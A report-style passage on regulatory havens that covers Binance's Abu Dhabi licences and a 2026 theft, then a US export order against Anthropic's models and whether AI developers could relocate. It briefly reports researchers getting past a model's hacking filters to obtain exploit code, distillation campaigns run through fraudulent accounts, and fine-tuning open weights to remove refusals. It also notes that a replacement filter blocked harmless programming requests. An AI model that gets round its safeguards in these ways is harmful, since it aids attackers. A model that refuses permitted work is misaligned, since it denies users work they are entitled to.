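In October 2025 President Trump pardoned Zhao. The White House said the Biden administration had prosecuted him as part of a war on cryptocurrency. Critics pointed to a deal earlier that year in which MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, invested $2 billion in Binance using the stablecoin USD1. World Liberty Financial, which the Trump family partly owns, issues USD1 and earns interest on the dollars backing it, so a payment of that size is worth a lot to the company. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and there is no public proof that the payment influenced the pardon.

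Zhao had already served his sentence when he was pardoned, and the pardon did not cancel Binance's own conviction or penalty. Other decisions that year did more to weaken enforcement. In April 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team, which had helped bring the Binance case. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuit against Binance the next month. In September Bloomberg News reported that the Justice Department was considering ending its monitorship of Binance early. FinCEN's monitor had a longer term under a separate agreement. It is unclear how much access either monitor still had by the autumn of 2026.

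The United States kept all the legal powers it had used in 2023, but a new administration was less willing to use them. This matters more for a firm with no serious supervisor at home, because no other regulator can take over when the country where it does business enforces its rules less. A later administration could become strict again, and a pardon for an exchange's founder would not protect the exchange from liability for new offences.

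### Three licences in Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) is a financial free zone in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the UAE. It has its own regulator, the Financial Services Regulatory Authority (FSRA), and its own courts, which apply English common law. ADGM gave Binance an approval in principle in 2022, and Dubai's crypto regulator gave a local Binance company a full licence in 2024. Neither step put the global exchange under a home regulator.

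That changed when the FSRA authorised Binance.com itself, through three companies that were to start regulated operations on 5 January 2026. Binance (2025) announced the approval on 8 December.

| Company | Permission | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Nest Exchange Limited (formerly Nest Services) | Recognised investment exchange | Runs trading on the exchange, including derivatives |
| Nest Clearing and Custody Limited | Recognised clearing house | Settles trades and holds customers' assets |
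| Nest Trading Limited (formerly BCI) | Broker-dealer | Handles trades outside the exchange, conversions between assets and other brokerage |

This division of jobs resembles the one in securities markets, and it addresses part of the Financial Stability Board's complaint that crypto exchanges combine the jobs in one firm. The licences also cover much more than FTX's registration in the Bahamas, which left out most of the FTX group. DL News reports that Binance planned to run its entire global exchange through the three companies. If it did, the FSRA could compare the trading records with the coins in custody without asking a foreign regulator for help. But the companies belong to the same group, and licensing them separately protects customers only if someone checks what passes between them.

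Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, declined to call Abu Dhabi the headquarters. According to EnterpriseAM, he confirmed only that the global platform would be governed from ADGM, and said that Binance's operations "remain distributed". The licence matters more than the word "headquarters", because Abu Dhabi became a home state when the FSRA took responsibility for the exchange, regardless of where its programmers work.

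Semafor's *Crypto giant Binance to transfer operations to Abu Dhabi* (2025) notes that Teng had been the regulator's chief executive. He ran the FSRA from 2015 to 2021 and joined Binance in August 2021. So the authority was licensing a firm led by its former head. An investment company backed by the authority's own government also held a $2 billion stake in the firm. Binance claimed more than 300 million registered users, while the UAE has about 11 million people.

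These connections do not prove that the FSRA was lenient. Teng had left more than four years earlier, and his knowledge of the rules may have helped Binance meet them. An investor with $2 billion at risk also has reason to want a well-run exchange. But if the FSRA found a serious fault, suspending Binance would damage a state-backed investment in order to protect customers who nearly all live abroad. The Bahamian government had welcomed FTX's spending but did not own part of the company.

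Binance's choice of Abu Dhabi fits the theory of bonding better than its earlier moves do. Binance said the licence offered credibility and access to other markets, and it needed both after its guilty plea. The FSRA already had a reputation among banks and funds, and a firm that wanted only to avoid scrutiny could have stayed without a headquarters.

### The theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, less than ten months after supervision was due to start, hackers stole about $6.3 billion of crypto from Binance. Malinga (2026) reports in *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* that they took it from wallets on ten blockchain networks. It was the largest crypto theft on record, more than four times the size of the Bybit theft. US authorities attributed the Binance theft to North Korea.

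According to Varghese's *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court*, the attack began with a fraudulent job offer to an engineer. Binance's early findings suggested that the hackers got in through the engineer's laptop, and the company saw no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. If the keys did not leak, the hackers probably got Binance's own systems to send the coins. Futurism's November 2026 account of the later investigation describes months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

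On 30 October, the FSRA said it was engaging closely with Binance and monitoring the incident, and that protecting clients was a priority, according to Ata in *FSRA confirms close engagement with Binance following security breach*. Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals for security checks and promised to cover all losses from its emergency fund and the company's own money.

Popowicz (2026) reports in *UAE regulator working with Binance after crypto heist* that by 2 November Binance said it had replaced $6 billion, and customers had withdrawn $5 billion. In mid-November Binance announced that it had finished covering the full $6.3 billion. The freeze on withdrawals ended only on 27 November, Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'*, so the earlier withdrawals must have been made before the suspension or through a partial reopening.

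The emergency fund had held about $1 billion at the start of the year, so most of the replacement must have come from elsewhere in the company. Binance described users' assets as fully backed. There is some support for this in the withdrawals, because Binance needed large reserves to pay out $5 billion within days of the theft. But the withdrawals do not show whether Binance borrowed any of the replacement coins, as Bybit did after its own theft, or whether anyone outside the company compared the new total with what Binance owed.

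### The $6.5 billion freezing order

Around 18 November, Binance announced that the ADGM Courts had granted it a worldwide freezing order covering up to $6.5 billion in assets. Such an order bars defendants from moving or spending their assets anywhere in the world. Justice William Stone issued the order against unidentified people because nobody could name the individual hackers. Binance also obtained injunctions over the stolen coins and orders to hand them over. Some injunctions named firms that held stolen coins but were not accused of wrongdoing.

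The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026) points out that the order does not itself recover any money. North Korean hackers will not obey a judge in Abu Dhabi, so the order's practical value lies in its effect on exchanges and token issuers. Binance's lawyers could serve it through blockchain networks and notify the market of 26,000 wallet addresses, updating the list as the coins moved. A firm that receives stolen coins after such a notice takes a legal risk if it releases them. Some firms also need a court's permission before they can return frozen coins.

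The company that issues a stablecoin can usually freeze stolen tokens at a particular address. Bitcoin has no issuer, so the thief controls it until it reaches an exchange or another firm willing to act. The stablecoin issuers Tether and Circle froze about $2.7 billion immediately after the theft. Others froze smaller amounts, bringing the total to about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss. American authorities then obtained court permission to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of it.

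Tether and Circle therefore did most of the freezing before the Abu Dhabi court acted. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports that the court later told 18 firms, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, to keep stolen tokens frozen, and set a further hearing for 1 December. Binance benefited from having a fast and capable court in its new home. But courts in England had granted similar orders against unknown crypto thieves for years, so Binance could probably have obtained one without moving.

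### Two large losses compared

FTX owed its customers about $8.7 billion when it failed, and Binance lost $6.3 billion. Both exchanges then faced heavy withdrawals. Most FTX customers waited more than two years for a first payment, while Binance's customers could withdraw again in about four weeks and, according to Binance, lost nothing.

The cause of each loss explains part of the difference. FTX's managers had taken customers' money and hidden the shortfall. Outside thieves emptied Binance's wallets in a single operation, and Binance disclosed the loss the next day. Binance could immediately ask the police, other exchanges and the courts for help, while FTX's managers could not have explained their shortfall without confessing that they had taken the money.

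The other difference was that Binance had enough money to replace the coins, partly because of profits it had earned while avoiding regulators. The three Abu Dhabi licences are not known to have required it to keep $6.3 billion available, and a smaller exchange with the same licences would probably have failed after the same theft. Its customers would then have depended on an insolvency process in a country where few of them lived.

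### Supervision before the theft

The FSRA knew of the general danger. In 2025 ADGM told licensed firms that a rigorous framework for managing cyber risk was a primary focus for the regulator, whatever the firm's size. In a 2026 notice, issued before the theft, ADGM warned of faster and more sophisticated attacks that used AI. It listed measures such as phishing-resistant logins, continuous monitoring and staff training, and reminded firms to report serious incidents within 24 hours of discovering them. The regulator issued its statement a day after the theft, so Binance may well have met that deadline.

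These notices went to every firm and reveal little about how the FSRA treated Binance. It is not publicly known whether FSRA inspectors examined how Binance approved withdrawals, tested what an attacker could do from an engineer's laptop, or found weaknesses that the company had yet to fix. It is also unclear which of the three companies held the stolen coins. If it was Nest Clearing and Custody, the theft was a failure in the function the FSRA had licensed it to perform. If another part of the group controlled the wallets, the licences covered less of the exchange than Binance's announcement implied.

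*Binance founder suggests security complacency before $6.3bn hack* (Essaid, 2026) reports that Zhao suggested in November that there had been complacency about security before the theft. A regulator may miss complacency if it only reads a firm's policies, which can look excellent. It has a better chance of noticing if it hires specialists to attack the firm's systems, but it could still miss the weakness that the hackers used. The theft alone is weak evidence of how well the FSRA supervised Binance, and so is the repayment.

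In *How the Binance heist raises regulatory and investment questions*, Cabral (2026) expected closer regulatory scrutiny after the theft. On 28 November, a day after withdrawals resumed, Al Bayan's *«بينانس» تبني إطاراً تنظيمياً في «سوق أبوظبي»* (2026) described Binance's structure in ADGM as covering the trading, clearing, custody and issuance of securities. Binance had apparently kept its place in the zone despite the theft. An FSRA report on what its inspectors had checked before 29 October would be more useful to customers than another promise that their assets are safe.

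## Governments courting frontier AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Unlike crypto exchanges in 2018, which needed a country that would let them operate, the leading AI developers already had one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are American companies, and the United States has most of the world's advanced computing capacity and had placed few federal rules on them. A government that wanted to attract them had to offer something they could not get at home. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's two best models, and at least one European government saw an opportunity to attract AI developers.

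### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted organisations that wanted to find and fix weaknesses in their own computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon got around some of Fable 5's filters and had the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes his demand that the company apply for a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and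 civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The demand covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not describe the evidence. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the filters.

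The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. The company said that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, no developer could release anything new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official instead blamed the company's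 reaction when the government raised its concerns. This suggests that the dispute was partly about trust.

### Whether the order was lawful

Export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical information that leave a country or reach foreigners inside it. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports without publishing a general rule. The letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

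Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds the legal argument new in several ways. The department treated the model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights, the numbers a developer produces by training a model. The department also treated use over the internet as an export, although a customer in Vienna who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer while the model stays on the server. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that such remote access was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

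The order was also unusually broad. The military intelligence rule is tied to specific countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual reason for concern.

One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. On 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. The government withdrew the order 18 days after issuing it, so the courts may never settle the question. If they do not, any US-based developer will have to plan for the possibility of another such order.

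### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore the model to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the model the public used, remained unavailable.

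OpenAI was also affected. On the same day, it released its newest models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the restriction applied to GPT-5.6. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give US agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, promptly report serious ways around its filters, and provide staff and computing for joint research.

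Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* quotes the end of the letter that lifted the controls, under which the department may bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic should "fail to adhere to its commitments". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. The US government gained closer access to a developer's unreleased models without passing a law, because it could threaten to stop the developer's sales.

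### Britain's request for an exemption

With crypto exchanges, market states usually worried that the home state would do too little, as the Bahamas did with FTX. In June 2026 market states had the opposite problem when Anthropic's home state acted within days of a release, and foreign customers lost a product their own governments had not objected to.

*Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore British access. A source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that officials thought any relaxation was more likely to apply worldwide than only to allies. The relaxation for Fable 5 did apply worldwide.

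Britain had a better claim to an exemption than most countries, because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the release. But an exemption for Britons would have been awkward to apply, because Anthropic would still have had to distinguish British users from all others, which it had said it could not do. When the government did make exceptions, it named organisations instead of nationalities, and Anthropic restored access to American organisations first.

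The European Commission publicly objected on 14 June, saying that measures such as the US export controls on Anthropic should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). A spokesman said the Commission was examining the effects on European users and called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty (News.at, *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic*, 2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026), but neither her statement nor the Commission's included an invitation for Anthropic to move.

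### Austria's letter

Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, made the invitation in a letter to Virkkunen, which the Austrian government released on 28 June. He proposed that Europeans "jointly explore the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He wrote that Europe could offer the company "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values" that suited it, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026).

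Pröll presented Anthropic as putting safety before speed. "This company would not be constrained in Europe; it would be set free," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. He also argued that Europe was dependent on any technology it did not produce and could use only with someone else's permission.

It is unclear how much of Anthropic Pröll wanted to bring to Europe. The Decoder describes the proposal as a transfer of the company's headquarters, but its wording, "establishment and participation", could also cover a new subsidiary or a European shareholding. The letter asked only that the idea be explored. Pröll did not explain how it could work and admitted that people would doubt it was possible, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, found striking. News reports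 of the letter mention no sum of money, no site for a data centre and no plan for American retaliation, though President Trump had threatened to tax foreign data centres.

They mention no exemption from European rules either. Malta and the Bahamas courted exchanges with new laws and their own regulators, whereas Pröll offered the EU's existing law as an attraction. This was sensible, since the EU could hardly have attracted Anthropic with lighter rules. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Anthropic already had to comply with the act to sell in Europe, so moving there would have added little regulation and removed none.

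Malta had also promised legal certainty in 2018, which for crypto exchanges meant knowing whether a token was a security. Anthropic's problem was instead that a minister could stop sales of its product in one afternoon, and Pröll was offering the company protection from its own government.

An ordinary European subsidiary would not have provided this protection. Anthropic already had an Irish company that contracted with its European customers, and those customers lost access to Fable 5 like everyone else. In November 2025, it had also announced offices in Paris and Munich. The Bavarian government celebrated the company's arrival as a milestone on Munich's way to becoming Europe's technology capital, but the engineers in Munich could not have kept the model running during the order. To escape an order like Lutnick's, Anthropic would at least have had to move control of its models out of the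 United States. In *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Toma (2026) doubts that even this would be enough, because the company would still depend on American chips and cloud providers, which Washington could restrict instead.

The offer of market access was also weaker than it sounds, since Anthropic was already selling to Europeans. Earlier in June the Commission had proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies and reduce reliance on American ones. The offer might have become more valuable if European governments later began to favour local suppliers, because a developer with a real European base could benefit. But the Commission's plan was to build up Europe's own industry, and it did not depend on persuading an American company to move there.

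Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the letter, and no later public answer from the company or the Commission is known. The Decoder thought it unlikely that the Commission would act. It also doubted that Anthropic would want to come to Europe, given the company's patriotic outlook and the risk of retaliation by Trump. It thought Europe had some leverage, however, because the money American developers earn there helps pay for training and data centres.

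The US government lifted the controls two days after the letter appeared, which removed the immediate reason for Austria's proposal. Nothing suggests that the EU and Anthropic began talks about a new headquarters. Pröll's underlying complaint was still valid, since the Commerce Department had kept the option of reimposing the controls.

### London offices and British safety tests

Britain had been courting American developers for longer and with more success. Its government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Both were non-binding statements of intent about using AI in public services and cooperating on security and investment. Britain also designated "AI growth zones", where it promised data centre builders faster planning permission and better access to electricity.

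Britain came closest to offering AI developers lighter rules in copyright law. In December 2024 the government proposed to let them train models on copyrighted works unless the owners objected, partly to attract more training to Britain. Musicians, writers and publishers who expected to lose from the change protested, many of them British and well known, and ministers backed away from the plan. Crypto laws rarely met this kind of opposition. The customers who might lose money in a Bahamian exchange, for example, had no vote in the Bahamas.

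The developers did expand in London. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reports that Anthropic took office space for 800 people, about four times its staff there at the time, and that OpenAI opened its first permanent British office. AI companies' leases in the city grew quickly:

| Period | London office space taken by AI companies |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 130,000 square feet |
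| 2025 | 211,000 square feet |
| January to April 2026 | 565,000 square feet, with another 288,000 under offer |

Talent and money seem to have attracted the companies more than rules did. Constantin attributes the expansion to both, and quotes a property developer who said it was "all about talent". London had many AI researchers, partly because Google DeepMind had been there since 2010. The article appeared the day before Lutnick's order, so the companies had not taken this space to escape it. The expansion also had a drawback for Britain, because the newcomers competed with British start-ups for staff.

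None of this gave Britain the power that home states had in the crypto cases, such as the Bahamas' power to shut down FTX's local company. Britain could inspect an office in London, but the models and the people who decided when to release them were mainly in California. Its AI Security Institute tested models before release with developers' consent but had no legal power to require the tests.

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). People in Britain feared that the US government would become the only one to review frontier models. That would leave other countries relying on reviews they could not check, and critics were already complaining that the Trump administration's AI security framework lacked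 transparency.

The refusal came about ten weeks after Anthropic had promised the US government more access to unreleased models, and the two may be connected. A company whose sales depend on one government's goodwill has reason to satisfy that government first, and may hesitate to show an unreleased model to anyone else. But the commitments Anthropic published did not forbid it from working with Britain, and a developer might also skip a voluntary test to save time.

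Britain later regained some access. The institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model in November, as the institute reported in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. But whether Britain could test a given model still depended on the company, despite the larger London office.

### El Salvador's protection from liability

El Salvador's offer to AI developers was the one most like those of the crypto havens. The country had made bitcoin legal tender in 2021, and in 2023 it exempted many technology businesses from income tax for 15 years. It attracted some crypto companies, including Tether, the issuer of the largest stablecoin, which said in January 2025 that it would move its headquarters there after obtaining a licence. That month El Salvador also weakened its bitcoin law to satisfy the International Monetary Fund, so shops no longer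 had to accept the currency.

In February 2025 the country's legislature passed a law to promote AI. It created a national AI agency and, broadly, protected developers that follow the law from liability for harm other people cause by misusing their systems. This protection might appeal to developers that publish models for anyone to download, since they cannot control how others use the copies.

The Salvadoran law gives much less protection to a company with customers abroad. If a developer incorporated in San Salvador and a criminal used its model to attack a hospital in Texas, the hospital would sue in Texas, where the court would most likely apply American law. The hospital could then try to collect from the developer's American bank accounts and customers. The Salvadoran law would help mainly if somebody sued in El Salvador. Malta's crypto licence had a similar weakness before MiCA. The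 Salvadoran law could still suit a small developer with no assets elsewhere.

No frontier developer is known to have moved its headquarters or its main training work to El Salvador. The best-known arrangement since the law passed is with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which agreed in December 2025 to provide its chatbot Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools. That made El Salvador a large customer of xAI, but the company did not need to move its legal home there to make the sale. Google opened an office in San Salvador in 2024, before the law existed. Malta's AI certificates apparently attracted few or no developers.

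### Whether any developer has moved for lighter rules

By December 2026, no frontier AI developer was known to have moved its legal home to another country for lighter rules. Developers had opened offices in London and Munich, and OpenAI had joined a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi, but their parent companies had stayed where they were.

The nearest exception is xAI, a frontier developer whose parent company did shop for a jurisdiction. SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. But Musk objected to Delaware's corporate law, and incorporating in Texas did not exempt xAI from any other state's rules on AI.

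Developers may have stayed partly because they had little to escape. Crypto exchanges left China in 2017 because China had closed them. No major AI developer has faced a lasting ban on training or selling its models at home, so it is not yet known how one would respond. Anthropic came closest in June 2026, under an order that lasted eighteen days. It complied within hours, changed its filters and promised the government more access, and there is no sign that it considered leaving. But it had little time to plan a move, and it expected from the start that it could get the order lifted.

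## Whether frontier AI developers can move as crypto firms did

AI developers have had little reason to leave the United States, so their staying does not show whether they could. Crypto firms did leave, but the best statistics on their mobility cover token sales, which needed even less equipment than an exchange.

### Token sales after the DAO Report

*Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) examines whether companies' token sales shifted to Europe after July 2017, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned sellers in its report on The DAO that many tokens were securities. EU authorities warned investors that year but made no binding rules on token sales.

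The researchers took an academic database of token offerings and added records from tracking websites, project documents and press releases. They assigned each offering to the seller's country of registration, or to its stated headquarters if they could not find a registration. They counted monthly offerings in eight world regions from January 2014 to December 2021.

The researchers compared the change in Europe with the change in the other regions over the same months. Token sales boomed almost everywhere in 2017 and 2018, so a before-and-after count for Europe alone would mislead. The averages in this table are calculated from the researchers' totals.

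| Token sales per month | Before July 2017 | From July 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.6 | 18.7 | +16.1 |
| Average of the seven other regions | 0.5 | 2.7 | +2.2 |
| Extra change in Europe | | | +13.9 |

The main result is thus about 14 extra European token sales a month. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 27.

Much of the 14 comes from Europe having started with more sales. Sales in the other regions grew by a factor of about 5.4. If Europe's had grown by the same factor, they would have reached about 14 a month, so the actual figure of 18.7 was about a third higher. Comparing growth rates instead of counts also gives an effect of about a third. Europe's share of all token sales rose from 43% to 50%, a real shift, but a much smaller one than the main result suggests.

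Places that courted crypto firms account for a large part of the estimated increase in monthly sales. When Sharma and colleagues excluded Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar, the estimate fell from 13.9 to 5.7 extra sales a month.

The study does not show that American projects moved. If many had left, North America should have lost ground to other regions, but the same calculation for North America gives a small gain of about 1.3 sales a month. American sales might have grown faster without the DAO Report, or new projects that would once have started in the United States may have started in Europe. Some of the shift may also be due to China's ban on token sales in September 2017, two months after the report. The researchers do not claim to have proved that the report caused the shift, and they acknowledge that other events could have contributed and that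 a seller's recorded location may be only its legal address.

Still, Europe did not rise above its earlier trend until July 2017, and the result agrees with earlier work by Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, who found that when one country restricted token sales, sales elsewhere rose for a while. Token sellers probably did respond to rules, and they could do so easily because most chose a country before they had much to move.

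### What each kind of firm has to move

A frontier AI developer needs much more than a company, a website and a bank account. The table compares a typical crypto exchange from around 2020 with a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

| | Crypto exchange | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A few hundred people, many able to work remotely (FTX had about 300) | Thousands, including researchers whom rivals nearby would gladly hire |
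| Computing | Rented servers, available in most countries | Very large numbers of advanced chips, which the United States controls |
| Electricity | Little | As much as a town or city |
| Contracts | Banks and market makers | Computing contracts that run for years |
| Investors | Founders and venture funds | American technology companies, large funds and sometimes public shareholders |

Anthropic's filing before its share sale in November 2026 disclosed $895.4 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). About $213.8 billion of this is subject to conditions or termination rights, which leaves roughly $682 billion that is harder to escape. Some payments run until 2045. By comparison, FTX's largest known physical commitment in the Bahamas was about $250 million of property.

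These contracts do not tie Anthropic's legal home to the United States. A new parent company in Dubai could in principle take them over and keep using the same data centres. But the American government would still have authority over the data centres, the engineers and the suppliers, so the move would achieve little. To escape American control, a developer would also have to move its computing, which these contracts make expensive.

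Tax law also discourages companies from moving only on paper. Under a 2004 law, the United States generally still taxes a company as American if it reincorporates abroad and its old shareholders still own at least 80% of it.

A haven that wanted to host a developer's largest training runs would have to build data centres very quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site that takes two years to build would need about eleven times the capacity of today's largest to be the largest when it opens. Few small countries have enough spare electricity for a site of that size.

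However, some computing is available to rent outside the leading developers. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Adding the AI labs within Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, 2026). The rest belongs to many other users, and some of it is outside the United States. Epoch AI expects that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, which would leave less for a newcomer in a haven to rent.

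### How much computing a strong model needs

The argument that hardware ties developers down weakened on 4 December 2026. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated the computing used to train them.

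Roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. This assumes that each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and that developers get 40% of that during training. A developer using newer chips would need fewer of them. The H100s would need something like 45 megawatts of electricity, and many countries have a data centre of that size or could build one. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost around $140 million, less than FTX spent on Bahamian property.

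A developer's final training runs are only part of its computing. It also needs chips to run many experiments on how to train the model and, later, to answer customers' questions. A haven could therefore host the training of a strong model more easily than it could host the business that produced it. Even so, Kaplan called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

The figure also leaves out some models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that the figure undermined proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that it covers only "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If so, the best models remain harder to move than the average Claude model.

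The disclosure matters for laws that cover models based on how much computing was used to train them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside regulation. Crypto firms rarely asked for rules that would cover more of their business. Anthropic, however, has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, even though it expects the change to affect its own models more than most rivals', according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

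### When the model moves and the company stays

Much of what a developer produces is the weights of a finished model, which fit on a few storage drives. Some developers publish them for anyone to download. A small company can then adapt the model, using a tiny fraction of the original computing, and run it on rented chips in almost any country. It can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The original developer cannot recall the copies, and the company that adapted the model holds no licence that a regulator in the developer's home state could withdraw.

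Companies can also copy abilities from models whose weights are secret. In distillation, they send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns that use networks of fraudulent accounts, and says laboratories abroad have relied on them extensively to keep up with American companies. It accuses the Chinese developer Zhipu of copying the hacking abilities of leading American models this way. Anthropic says the resulting models lack safeguards strong enough for their abilities.

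Anthropic competes with these laboratories and has an interest in portraying their progress as theft. It reports that new defences have cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90–99%, so this method may now yield less. But if even part of the account is right, a country can acquire advanced AI without attracting a frontier developer, whereas no crypto haven could acquire an exchange's customers by copying its software.

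### How EU law reaches developers elsewhere

A developer based outside the EU must comply with the AI Act if it offers a general-purpose model there, and must normally appoint a representative in the EU before doing so. The representative keeps the model's technical documents available to the authorities and answers their questions. The act can also apply to a foreign company if people in the EU use the output of its AI system, which makes it harder to avoid the law by running the system abroad.

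The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of its training material. According to the act's preamble, the copyright duty should apply wherever the training took place. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but is not binding by itself, so a developer that trained its model in a country with looser copyright rules could still argue that the duty does not apply.

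The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so a Claude model can qualify even if its training stayed below Kaplan's figure of 10^26. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Providers of openly published models are exempt from some of the act's ordinary duties, including appointing a representative, unless their models carry systemic risk.

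Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their sale and imposing fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion, wherever it is incorporated.

The Commission supervises general-purpose models, so a developer cannot pick a lenient national regulator as crypto firms can under MiCA. A developer that moved from Dublin to Valletta would still be supervised by the Commission.

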